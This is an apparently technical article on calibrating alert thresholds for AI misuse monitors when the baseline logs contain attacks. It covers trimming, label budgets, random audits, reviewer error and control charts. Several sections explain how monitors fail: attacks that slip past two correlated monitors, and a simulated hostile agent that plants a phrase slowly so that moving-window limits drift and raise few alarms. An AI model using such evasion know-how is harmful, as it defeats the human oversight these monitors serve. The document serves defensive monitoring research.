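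*Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) presents a newer method that relies on symmetry rather than on a normal shape. Few attacks have unusually low scores, so if benign scores were symmetric, the operator could measure how far the 0.1th percentile lies below the median and place the threshold the same distance above it. With 5,000 attacks in the running example, this gives a threshold of 3.10, and it would also be about right for the t distribution. But many monitors give most benign sessions a score near the bottom of the scale, so the scores are not symmetric. If benign scores followed the exponential distribution, the mirrored threshold would flag a quarter of them.

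### Several scores at once

Some monitors produce more than one score for a session, and a session can have an unusual combination of scores even if each score is ordinary. Hotelling's T² measures this. For a vector of scores x, with baseline mean μ and covariance matrix S,

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose a monitor scores an agent's actions and its chain of thought separately, and that in benign sessions both scores have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8. A session that scores 2.5 for its actions and 0 for its chain of thought is below the individual limit of 3.09 on both scores. Its T² is 17.4, above the 13.8 that one benign session in a thousand would exceed. A session that scores −2.5 for its actions and 0 for its chain of thought has the same T², so the operator would have to ignore alerts on sessions that look unusually innocent.

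Attacks in the baseline distort the covariance matrix S just as they distort a standard deviation. *Statistical Monitoring of the Covariance Matrix in Multivariate Processes* (2020) names two widely used robust replacements, the minimum volume ellipsoid and the minimum covariance determinant. The second method finds a tightly packed subset of the data and calculates the mean and covariance from it. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (2021) describes the algorithm, which starts with one subset and keeps switching to another as long as this lowers the determinant of the subset's covariance matrix, a measure of the volume the subset occupies. The analyst then measures the distance of every point from the final subset's mean, including points outside the subset.

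T² fails when there are more variables than observations, because S then has no inverse. That could happen with a customer who has 20 sessions, each with 50 scores. Ebadi, Chenouri and Steiner (2021), in *Phase I Analysis of High-Dimensional Processes in the Presence of Outliers*, keep only the variances and look for the subset, often just over half of the data, in which their product is smallest. They correct the final limit for skewness but derive it by assuming the data are multivariate normal. Using many scores instead of one therefore doesn't solve the tail problem, and an operator is even less able to check the shape of a tail in 50 dimensions.

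### Allowing for a stated number of attacks

An operator can avoid assumptions about the benign tail by setting an upper bound on the number of attacks. Suppose at most k of the n baseline sessions are attacks. The operator sets the threshold at the score ranked

k + α(n − k)

from the top. At most k of the sessions down to that rank are attacks, so at least α(n − k) of them are benign. The threshold can't be higher than the one the operator would have chosen from the benign sessions alone, and the detection rate can't be lower. This holds for any distribution of benign scores and any attack scores, including scores that an attacker has chosen to do the most harm.

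For a log of a million sessions and k = 5,000, the rank is 5,000 + 995 = 5,995. If the log was in fact clean, the threshold falls to 2.51 and about 6,000 benign sessions per million raise alerts, six times as many as planned. The cost is much lower when k is small compared with the 1,000 planned alerts:

| Allowance k | Rank | False-positive rate, clean log | False-positive rate, k attacks in the log | Detection rate, k attacks in the log |
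|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,200 | 0.12% | 0.10% | 82.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | 0.20% | 0.12% | 83.1% |
| 5,000 | 5,995 | 0.60% | 0.17% | 85.8% |

An allowance of 200 matches the 0.02% contamination that seemed plausible for weapons requests in public traffic. It would add at most about 200 false alerts per million sessions, which is a small burden for the protection it gives. An allowance of 5,000 makes sense only if reviewers can handle several times the planned number of alerts, or if the operator has good reason to expect that much contamination.

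The bound should be high enough that the log is unlikely to exceed it, rather than a best guess. In the earlier example of accounts that send 1,000 attacks each, with one such account per log on average, an allowance of 1,000 would be too small for 26% of logs. An allowance of 3,000 would cover 98% of them, but would raise the false-positive rate on a clean log to 0.4%. If the log exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer applies, but the allowance still helps. For example, with 10,000 attacks in the log and an allowance of 5,000, the threshold is 3.77 and catches 59% of attacks. Without an allowance, the threshold could catch at most 10%.

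### Certified conformal methods

Researchers in conformal prediction reached similar limits from a different starting point. Their usual task is classification, in which the method gives a set of possible labels for each input. It guarantees that its coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label, is at least 1 − α. The method sets its threshold from a calibration set, which an attacker may have poisoned.

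*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) assumes that an attacker can change at most k calibration inputs, each by no more than a fixed distance, or flip at most k labels. The method considers every calibration set that such changes could have turned into the observed one, and uses the most cautious threshold that any of them would give. The original clean set must be among them, so the coverage guarantee still holds. The allowance rule works the same way but puts no limit on how far a score can move. This is more realistic for an AI monitor, because an attack is usually an entirely different session, not a slightly altered benign one.

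However, an operator who wants to protect detection needs the lowest threshold consistent with k changes. Coverage in classification corresponds to a benign session passing without an alert, so an operator who copied the method directly would choose the highest such threshold, which would limit false positives instead.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, allow a stronger attacker, who can add, delete and relabel points. They split the calibration data into separate parts, set a threshold from each and combine the resulting label sets by vote. One added or deleted point can affect only one part, so it can change only one vote. Their guarantee is also more specific, since it applies to the label set for an individual input. It certifies that the attacker can't remove a label from that set, or can't add one.

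They tested this on a standard set of small images, splitting 1,000 calibration images into 22 parts and aiming for 90% coverage. With 4 poisoned images, more than 93% of the label sets were guaranteed not to lose a label. With 15, more than 87% were guaranteed not to gain one. The sets tolerate more poisoning before gaining a label than before losing one because a label needs at least 18 of the 22 votes to be included. Four changed votes can't remove a label that had all 22, and 15 can't add a label that had two or fewer.

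These certificates wouldn't help much with heavy contamination at a monitor's usual target. Fifteen images in 1,000 is 1.5% contamination, or 0.15 times a 10% target, while 5,000 attacks in a million sessions is 0.5%, or five times a 0.1% target. At a 0.1% target, each part needs at least 999 sessions, so a log of a million sessions can be split into at most 1,001 parts. Five thousand attacks could reach every part, and the certificates would then guarantee nothing. The simpler allowance rule still gives a usable threshold in that case.

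The low ceiling on excess false alerts derived earlier assumes that attackers add sessions and leave the benign ones alone. Someone who can replace reference points and choose them by score can remove the high benign scores and lower the threshold. *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), which looks for anomalies in series of texts, found that such replacement raised the false-positive rate to 9.4% when it affected 5% of the reference points and 24.2% when it affected 20%, close to the roughly 10% and 25% that simple counting predicts for a 5% target. Outsiders can rarely delete entries from a provider's log, but a careless cleaning step could have the same effect.

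Much of the later work on robust conformal prediction deals with altered test inputs instead of poisoned calibration data. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduce the computation needed to guarantee robustness to altered inputs, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) extends the guarantee to other measures of loss. All three assume clean calibration points, which an operator with a contaminated log does not have.

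*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) does address unlabelled, contaminated logs, but its method protects the false-positive rate. If at most a share π of the log consists of outliers, only the top α(1 − π) of the log, less a margin for sampling error, can raise alerts. In the running example, that would move the threshold from the thousandth-highest score to the 995th before the margin is subtracted. With the error parameter set to 0.05, the margin at a million sessions is 0.136% of the log. This exceeds the target false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the monitor would never raise an alert. The operator would need about 1.9 million sessions before the method could set a finite threshold. Balachandran tested the method at a target of 10%, where the margin matters less. It kept the false-positive rate below target in all 1,695 cases in which benign data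 had drifted, and its detection rate was typically about two-thirds that of a threshold set with labels.

He also proves that no method can protect both rates without labels or further assumptions. Consider a clean log in which benign scores have a heavy upper tail, and another log in which 0.5% of the sessions are attacks that score like the top 0.1% of benign sessions. With the right proportions, the two logs have exactly the same distribution of scores, so any rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike. A rule that keeps the false-positive rate at or below α in the clean log can catch at most a share

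α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the attacks in the other. For α = 0.1% and π = 0.5%, that is 16.7%. A threshold at the 5,995th-highest score would catch all of these attacks, but its false-positive rate in the clean log would be 0.6%. A median-based limit appears to avoid this choice only because it assumes that benign scores don't have the heavy tail. Labels for some of the high-scoring sessions could tell the operator which of the two logs it is.

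## Labelling part of the baseline by hand

Reviewers who can't read a whole log can label its highest-scoring sessions, which largely determine the threshold, or a random sample, which lets them estimate how common attacks are. In the worked example with 5,000 attacks, labelling about 5,100 of the highest-scoring sessions restores the clean threshold, and the operator needs far fewer labels when working from a random part of the log. Both approaches depend on reviewers recognizing the attacks they read.

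### Deleting the top scores unread

Bashari and colleagues test two ways to clean a baseline. The simpler one, Naive-Trim, uses no labels. The operator guesses the number of attacks, deletes that many sessions from the top of the ranking, and calculates conformal p-values from the rest.

Naive-Trim causes too many false alerts even when the guessed number of attacks is exactly right. In the log with 5,000 attacks, it deletes the 5,000 highest-scoring sessions. About 930 of these are benign, so it removes the high benign scores that should determine the threshold. The new threshold is the 5,995th-highest score in the original log, the same as with an allowance of 5,000, and the false-positive rate is 0.17%. Operators who use the allowance rule accept the extra alerts to protect detection, but Naive-Trim is meant to hit the 0.1% target.

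Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, gives a general formula for this distortion. Let A be a session's monitor score, let K be 1 if the operator keeps the session and 0 if not, and let p_b be the share of benign sessions that the operator keeps. Trimming changes the share of benign sessions that score at or below t by

Cov(1{A ≤ t}, K) / p_b,

where 1{A ≤ t} equals 1 if A is at most t and 0 otherwise. The change is zero if, among benign sessions, the decision to keep or delete has nothing to do with the score. Naive-Trim decides by score alone, but an operator could also delete sessions for other reasons, such as a suspicious payment card. If the operator keeps a share p_a of the attacks, the contamination fraction changes from ε to

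ε′ = ε p_a / ((1 − ε) p_b + ε p_a).

Suppose a payment check flags 80% of the 5,000 attacks, regardless of their scores, and 1% of benign sessions. Deleting the flagged sessions lowers contamination from 0.5% to 0.1%, which raises detection from 20% to 71% without anyone having to read a session. If the check flagged attacks and benign sessions at the same rate, contamination would stay at 0.5%.

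### Reading down from the highest score

Bashari and colleagues' main method, Label-Trim, replaces the guess with a budget of m labels:

1. Rank the baseline sessions by score.
2. Have reviewers label the m highest.
3. Delete the sessions they label as attacks and keep the ones they label as benign.
4. Calculate conformal p-values from everything that is left, including the sessions nobody read.

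To recover the clean threshold, reviewers must read far enough down to find the top 0.1% of benign sessions. The log with 5,000 attacks has 995,000 benign sessions, so they need to find about 995. They will also review about 4,093 attacks along the way, for a total of roughly 5,100 reviews. They can stop once the benign sessions they have found make up 0.1% of the sessions left in the log, so they don't need to know ε.

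Nobody has to find the other 907 or so attacks to set the threshold, but the monitor will go on missing attacks like them.

A smaller budget recovers only part of the lost detection:

| Sessions labelled | Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.84 | 0.00006% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 4.26 | 0.001% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 3.79 | 0.008% | 58% |
| 3,000 | 3.42 | 0.03% | 72% |
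| 4,000 | 3.19 | 0.07% | 79% |
| 5,088 | 3.09 | 0.10% | 82% |

Reviewers would need far fewer labels at the contamination levels that seem plausible for most monitors. They would need about 1,820 with 1,000 attacks in the log, 1,160 with 200 attacks, and 1,000 with none.

An operator who can't label 5,100 sessions can calibrate on a random sample of the log instead. A random tenth has about 500 attacks and 99,500 benign sessions, so reviewers reach the clean threshold after about 510 labels. The threshold is noisier because it depends on about 100 benign sessions instead of 995, but the false-positive rate would usually be between 0.08% and 0.12%, and detection between 80% and 83%. With a random 10,000 sessions, about 51 labels are enough, and detection would usually be between 76% and 86%, compared with 40% after 1,000 labels on the full log.

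Reading from the top of the sample matters. If reviewers instead labelled 5,100 random sessions from the full log and used only the benign ones as a baseline, the threshold would be the fifth-highest score among them. The false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.20%.

### The guarantee for Label-Trim

Reading from the top creates a statistical problem. Reviewers have checked the highest baseline scores but not the new session, so the two no longer have the same status. Bashari and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 shows that this hardly matters if m ≤ α(n + 1). Under that condition,

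P(p ≤ α) ≤ α + 1/(n₀ + 1) − E[n₁′/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F̂₁′(Q′))].

Here n₀ is the number of benign sessions, n₁′ is the number of attacks still in the log, Q′ is the new threshold, and F̂₁′(Q′) is the share of those attacks that score at or below it. The bound has the same form as the one for an uncleaned log, with an extra 1/(n₀ + 1), which is about one in a million here. If many high-scoring attacks remain, the last term keeps the false-positive rate below its target, so a small labelling budget reduces detection rather than adding false alerts.

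To prove this, Bashari and colleagues imagine adding the new session to the log before the labelling and allowing one more label. The procedure then treats the new session like every other benign one. This imagined procedure never gives a higher threshold than the real one, so its false-positive rate is an upper bound on the real rate. The theorem also assumes that benign sessions are independent draws from one distribution, that the scoring model was trained on separate data, and that the labels are right.

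For a million sessions and a 0.1% target, the condition allows only 1,000 labels, well short of 5,100. A simpler argument covers larger budgets. A new session raises an alert only if, with itself counted in, at most α(n + 1) sessions score as high as it does. Correct labels never remove a benign session, so at most α(n + 1) of these can be benign. A new benign session is equally likely to take any rank among the n₀ + 1 benign scores, so its chance of raising an alert is at most

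α(n + 1) / (n₀ + 1).

In the worked example, the bound on the false alert rate is 0.1005%, however many labels reviewers assign and whenever they stop. This is slightly looser than the theorem's bound, but the difference would be only about five extra false alerts per million sessions.

### Tests on nine datasets

Bashari and colleagues tried the methods on six image datasets and three tabular ones, averaging over 100 random splits. The datasets come with correct labels, so their simulated reviewers made no mistakes. The image baselines had 3,000 images each, and reviewers labelled 50. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the averages were:

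| Method | False-positive rate at 1%, 3% and 5% contamination | Detection, relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| 50 images labelled at random | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0, 0, 0 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

Naive-Trim's detection rate is high because it exceeds the target false-alarm rate, by a factor of more than three at 5% contamination. Label-Trim matched a perfectly clean baseline at 1% contamination and came close at 3%. Its 50 labels couldn't remove all 90 outliers in the 3% baseline, but it only had to remove those with high scores. The 50 images chosen at random for labelling were too few to allow any alert at a 1% target.

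The results for one dataset, where the outliers were pictures of textures, fit the rule for how far to read. At 3% contamination, about 29 ordinary images and 21 outliers would be above a clean threshold, so 50 labels should be just enough. With that many, Label-Trim reached 99% of the detection possible with clean data. At 5% contamination, reviewers would have needed about 62 labels, and Label-Trim reached 95% with 50. Even with all outliers removed from the baseline, the detector caught only 22% of new outliers.

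With a 2% false-positive target, the threshold lies further down the ranking, so the same 50 labels recovered less. At 5% contamination, the false-positive rate averaged 1.4%, and detection was 1.38 times that of the uncleaned baseline, compared with 1.67 times for clean data.

The tabular data gave similar results. On the shuttle benchmark, with a baseline of 2,500 and 3% outliers, 40 to 50 labels raised detection almost to the level of clean data at a 2% false-positive target. Larger labelling budgets exceeded the theorem's limit of 50, but the false-positive rate did not rise above the target. The image tests at a 1% target also exceeded the theorem's limit, which was 30 in that case.

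### Random audits

Reading from the top can't reveal attacks with low scores. To estimate how many attacks the whole log contains, reviewers need a random sample.

If a share ε of the log consists of attacks, the chance that n random sessions include none is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − ε) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If reviewers audit n sessions and find no attacks, the attack rate ε is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. If ε were any higher, they would have had a better than 95% chance of finding at least one attack. The bound comes from solving (1 − ε)^n = 0.05, using the approximation ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ε for small ε. A bound of 0.01% takes 30,000 reviews with no attacks found. If reviewers find one attack, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if they find two, to about 6.3/n.

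A random audit can supply the upper bound that the allowance rule needs. If reviewers audited 3,000 sessions and found no attacks, that would justify an allowance of 1,000 attacks in a million sessions, which doubles the false-positive rate on a clean log to 0.2%. If they audited 30,000 and found none, the allowance could fall to 100, for a false-positive rate of 0.11%. But on a clean log, reviewers could get the exact threshold by reading the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions, so a random audit is an inefficient way to set a threshold.

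A random audit gives a fair estimate of the detection rate because the attacks it finds include low-scoring ones, which reviewers would miss by reading down from the highest scores. In the log with 5,000 attacks, a random audit of 30,000 sessions would find about 150, enough to estimate the detection rate to within roughly six percentage points. With 200 attacks in the log, it would find about six, too few for a useful estimate.

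Even a large audit gives little information about the rarest attacks. In Anthropic's search for break-ins, the first filter ruled out about 472 million transcripts. If a random sample of 30,000 of these contained no break-ins, the full set could still contain 47,000.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

If reviewers recognize only a share s of the attacks they read, the chance of finding none becomes (1 − sε)ⁿ, and the bound becomes 3/(sn). To keep the bound at 0.01%, the audit needs 37,500 sessions if reviewers recognize 80% of attacks and 60,000 if they recognize half.

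Epidemiologists make the same correction when they try to show that a disease is absent. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* also allows for false positives. The chance that a random animal tests positive is

p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp),

where p is the share infected, Se (sensitivity) is the share of infected animals that test positive, and Sp (specificity) is the share of healthy animals that test negative. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* uses this to calculate how many positives a survey can tolerate. If N is the sample size, a the false-positive rate, b the sensitivity and t the limit to be established, the maximum number U satisfies

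U + z√U = N[a + (b − a)t],

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of attacks and wrongly flag 0.1% of benign sessions, and the operator wants to show that ε is below 0.02%. With 30,000 reviews, U is 26, but reviewers would flag about 30 sessions even in a log without attacks, so the audit would usually fail. Ten times as many reviews would help, but having someone else carefully read the 30 or so flagged sessions would take much less work.

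Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content every day. When 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positives are false. If the error rates are known, the standard correction, called Rogan–Gladen, is

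ε = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The correction works less well for rare attacks, because it subtracts one small number from another that is nearly equal. In the audit just described, with 200 attacks in a million sessions, reviewers would flag about 35 sessions, 30 of them benign. The correction would leave about 5, with a chance error of about 6.

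The way reviewers pick sessions matters too. Reading every session from a few hundred accounts may be convenient, but sessions from one account tend to be alike. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the penalty for sampling b animals from each herd as a design effect of

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where ρ measures how similar animals in the same herd are. With 100 sessions from each of 300 accounts and ρ = 0.2, D is 20.8. The 30,000 sessions are then worth only about 1,440 independent ones, and a clean audit bounds ε at about 0.2% instead of 0.01%. Picking 30,000 sessions at random from the whole log avoids this penalty, even if the attacks come from a few accounts.

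### Sampling high scores more heavily

Stratified sampling combines the two approaches. The operator divides the log into bands by score, samples some bands more heavily than others, and scales up the counts for each band.

Suppose reviewers have already read every session scoring above 3.09 in the log with 5,000 attacks. The band from 2 to 3.09 has about 22,400 sessions, of which 793, or 3.5%, are attacks. A random sample of 1,000 sessions from this band would include about 35 attacks, enough to estimate the band's total number of attacks to within about 260. A random sample of the same size from all sessions below 3.09 would include about one attack.

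The lowest band still needs its own sample. It has about 972,000 sessions and only 114 attacks, so 1,000 random reviews would probably find none. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of about 2,900 attacks in the band. Stratification saves labels only where the monitor's scores help find attacks, and attacks that the monitor can't recognize will be in the lowest band, which is sampled most thinly.

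Pinterest's system samples content with a probability that rises continuously with both the number of views and a risk score, then divides each result by that probability to undo the bias. Over a year of use, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk score less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed unbiased, but their confidence intervals grew by up to 63%. Using the score's fourth power instead of the score itself made the intervals 2.9 times as wide, because a few items that were unlikely to be picked then dominated the estimate.

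### Comparing two monitors

A second monitor can help to estimate how many attacks the first one missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by marking those they catch and checking how many turn up in a second catch. If one monitor finds n₁ confirmed attacks, another finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version by Chapman that is better for small counts:

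N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1.

If one monitor finds 4,000 attacks, the other finds 3,000, and 2,400 attacks appear in both sets, the estimated total is 5,000, although reviewers have seen only 4,600 of them. Software engineers have used the method since the 1990s to estimate how many defects inspectors have missed.

The method assumes that the second monitor is no more likely to catch an attack the first one caught than any other attack. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 5,000 attacks look harmless to both monitors. Of the other 4,000, one monitor catches 90% and the other 75%, independently. They catch 3,600 and 3,000 attacks, with 2,700 in common, so the estimate is 4,000, which misses the 1,000 hidden attacks. The estimate can also be too high if the monitors tend to catch different attacks, as they may when one reads only the agent's actions and the other only its chain of thought,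 because the overlap would then be small. Wrongly confirmed attacks also make the estimate too high.

Agreement between models can mislead in the same way. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that upper limits on error rates based on agreement fail when models make the same mistakes, because models that consistently share mistakes don't contradict each other. Even valid estimates may not be precise enough. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions that researchers applied the animal-counting method to language models looking for labelling errors and got intervals too wide to be useful.

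### How reliable human reviewers are

Recent studies of AI transcripts suggest that careful people often miss problems. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two annotators independently check 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a genuine defect. Chapman's formula gives an estimate of about 17 defective conversations in total, so the annotator who flagged 9 probably caught about half.

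The two annotators agreed on 90% of the conversations, but most conversations had no defect, so even careless annotators would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, and here it was 0.61. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports a similar pattern on one set of 30 agent runs, where two annotators agreed on 27 runs and kappa was 0.52.

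Judging whether behaviour is acceptable can be harder still. In *PreAct-Bench*, people rated agents' conduct on academic tasks with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54, another measure of agreement corrected for chance. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated AI assistants' responses, and a typical worker's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. Security staff with a written policy should do better than crowdworkers, but these results are a reason to measure the staff's accuracy rather than assume it.

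If reviewers recognized only half of the high-scoring attacks in the worked example, the log would in effect have 0.25% contamination, and a 0.1% threshold could catch at most 40% of attacks. Two independent reviewers who each recognized half would together recognize three-quarters, which would raise that maximum to 80%.

Reviewers sometimes press the wrong key. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an annotator gave 60 verdicts without knowing which version of a system they were judging, and three of them were slips of this kind. A 5% slip rate in the worked example would leave about 200 high-scoring attacks in the log and delete about 50 benign sessions. Detection would still be about 80%. Asking reviewers to confirm each verdict would remove most of that small loss.

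### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

People can't read enough sessions for the larger designs. Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 runs a week in the summer of 2026. At that rate, 5,100 reviews would take two years and 30,000 more than eleven. An AI reviewer can finish either number within a day. Pinterest's AI reviewer labels more than a million items a day, and its accuracy on a test set labelled by experts was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy.

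Agent runs seem harder to label than pictures and posts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three AI models with human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The models agreed well with people on simple checks, such as whether the agent had read certain files. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action through a long log. In the insurance study, a committee of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 found only one of the five violations that people had found in the 30 runs. It also flagged two runs that people considered acceptable. Five violations are too few to estimate the committee's detection rate, but the results show that having three strong models vote doesn't guarantee a good one.

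Extra AI reviewers help less than independent reviewers would, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the design-effect formula, the ten are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

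Choosing better or more varied models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

An AI reviewer that shares the monitor's blind spots does more harm in a random audit than when it labels the top-scoring sessions. In an audit, it would pass every attack that both it and the monitor consider harmless, and the operator would wrongly conclude that the log was nearly clean. Its mistakes distort the threshold mainly when it dismisses attacks that the monitor scored highly. An operator could therefore let an AI reviewer label most of the top-scoring sessions, have people recheck a sample of those it calls benign, and keep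 more of the human reviewers' time for random audits.

An audit also needs some evidence that its reviewers can find attacks at all. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the automatic check on the food-ordering agent passed all 100 conversations in a batch where a person had confirmed 23 defects. The AI judge had detected many such problems, but its quality ratings were never connected to the check. When the reported rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula can't give a positive estimate, and 3/(sn) gives no bound if s might be zero. METR created its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) for a similar reason. It had begun using AI monitors on its evaluations without any reliably labelled transcripts to test them on, so it had people review a set by hand.

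### Unclear sessions and scattered attacks

Some sessions are ambiguous even to a careful reader. Suppose reviewers can't decide about 300 of the sessions above the threshold in the worked example. If they keep all 300 as benign and all are attacks, the false-positive rate falls to 0.07% and detection falls to 79%. If they delete all 300 and all are benign, the false-positive rate rises to 0.13% and detection rises to 84%. The operator can calculate both thresholds and see whether the difference matters. Reviewers may also find it easier to judge whether a similar session should raise an alert in future than to judge what the user intended. If a similar session should raise an alert, the ambiguous one doesn't belong in the baseline.

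*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* handled such cases by giving an AI reviewer written definitions and worked examples, and telling it to mark difficult transcripts as a "tough call". A second model then tried to refute the verdicts the first had marked as severe, and people spot-checked the results.

Attacks that consist of many harmless-looking sessions are a bigger problem, because no single session is an attack by itself. Reviewers who read one session at a time would miss almost all of these attacks, so the operator couldn't use a clean audit to estimate how many there were. Reviewers could judge whole accounts instead. If they found 3,000 accounts to be clean, the rule of three would put the share of malicious accounts below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but at 100 sessions per account, they would have to read 300,000 sessions.

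Even whole accounts may look harmless if an attacker uses many of them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested a monitor that connects related sessions from different accounts. In simulated traffic with many benign sessions, it caught 65.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the best ordinary monitor at the same rate. That false-positive rate is almost 15 times the target in the worked example. Such a monitor could still help prepare an audit, because reviewers could label the groups of sessions it connects instead of judging each session alone.

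## Fixed and regularly updated baselines

A threshold can become wrong even if its baseline contained no attacks, because benign sessions change. People find new uses for a model, the provider releases new versions, and agents get new tools. If the average benign score in the worked example rises by half a standard deviation over a year, the old threshold of 3.09 flags 0.48% of benign sessions, nearly five times the target. If benign and attack scores both fall by that amount instead, detection drops from 82% to 66%, although a new threshold of 2.59 would restore it while keeping the share of benign sessions flagged at the target. Operators therefore recalculate thresholds from recent sessions, which may include attacks that the old threshold missed.

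### Two kinds of window

A fixed window is a stretch of past data that the operator chooses once. On a control chart, the operator calculates the limits for all later times from observations 1 to T₀. A moving window covers the most recent w observations, from t − w to t − 1, and the operator recalculates the limits from them at each time t. Any large enough change in benign behaviour leads to false alarms with a fixed window, whereas the limits from a moving window adjust to the change.

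Regularly updated baselines also adapt to attacks. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that a lasting shift can raise the alarm rate only until the window has filled with shifted data. This takes w observations, after which the alarm rate is exactly what it was before the shift. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the shift moves their distribution without changing its shape. Once the new observation and the whole window have moved by the same amount, the distance between them in standard deviations is the same as before.

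The alarms can fade much sooner than that, because the first shifted observations also widen the limits, which is another case of masking. With a window of 200 observations, a limit of three standard deviations and a sudden shift of four, the average new observation exceeds the limit for only about the first nine observations after the shift if nobody removes the flagged ones.

### A control chart for a group of agents

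Helm and colleagues tested both kinds of window on simulated groups of AI agents that learn from one another. The main group had five copies of GPT-4o-mini, each with its own memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers, and the other ten had answers that changed with a probability of 4% at each step, as the answer to a question about the weather might. Each agent started with a fifth of the answers and had to get the rest by asking the others.

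To monitor the group, the researchers asked every agent the questions, converted the answers into vectors and measured how much the vectors differed between agents and over time. They reduced these differences to one number for the group at each step and plotted it on a chart with upper and lower limits.

The chart raised repeated false alarms when its limits came from a fixed window, steps 100 to 300. The number drifted below the lower limit although the agents were only keeping up with changing answers. The direction of the compressed scale is arbitrary, so the drift could as easily have crossed the upper limit. With a moving window of 200 steps, the number stayed mostly inside the limits.

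The researchers then had one agent turn against the group at step 400. The probability that it would reply with a planted phrase instead of an answer rose to 75%. When the rise took 10 steps, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row, but when it took 800, the chart raised few because its limits moved along with the group. The gradual change also did more lasting harm to the other agents' accuracy, which fell sharply and partly recovered after the fast change but declined slowly to a lower level after the gradual one.

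These were single runs, so Helm and colleagues ran each of three conditions 100 times: no attack, a rise over 100 steps and a rise over 800 steps. To save money, they replaced the language model with a simple rule that looked up stored answers, which had behaved similarly to the model in a direct comparison. The 800-step rise caused fewer alarms than the 100-step rise with limits of two, three and five standard deviations. At five, its alarm rate was almost the same as with no attack. Both rises ended at 75%, so the difference came from their speed.

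Results varied more in larger simulations of gradual change, with up to 100,000 agents. In one setting, 100 hostile agents out of 100,000 got the phrase into the memories of 57% of the others, while the moving chart raised alarms at 0.65 times the rate in matched runs without an attack. In some other settings the ratio was above 1, but it was based on four alarms or fewer. With the original 50 questions, a single hostile agent reached every other agent, and in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose to 1.4 to 1.8 times normal. That increase is statistically significant over 30 pairs of runs, but an operator watching one system would have trouble noticing it.

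### Proofs and conjectures

The main theorem in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* concerns moving windows. For any window length and any limit, some gradual change can shift the group's number by any chosen amount up to a ceiling while keeping the alarm rate as close to normal as desired. The result requires a minimum number of hostile agents and rests on five assumptions. One is that without an attack the observations are independent and their distribution never changes, which Helm and colleagues acknowledge isn't true even of their simulations. Three others, which the researchers did not derive from data, link the amount of hostile activity to its effect on the chart.

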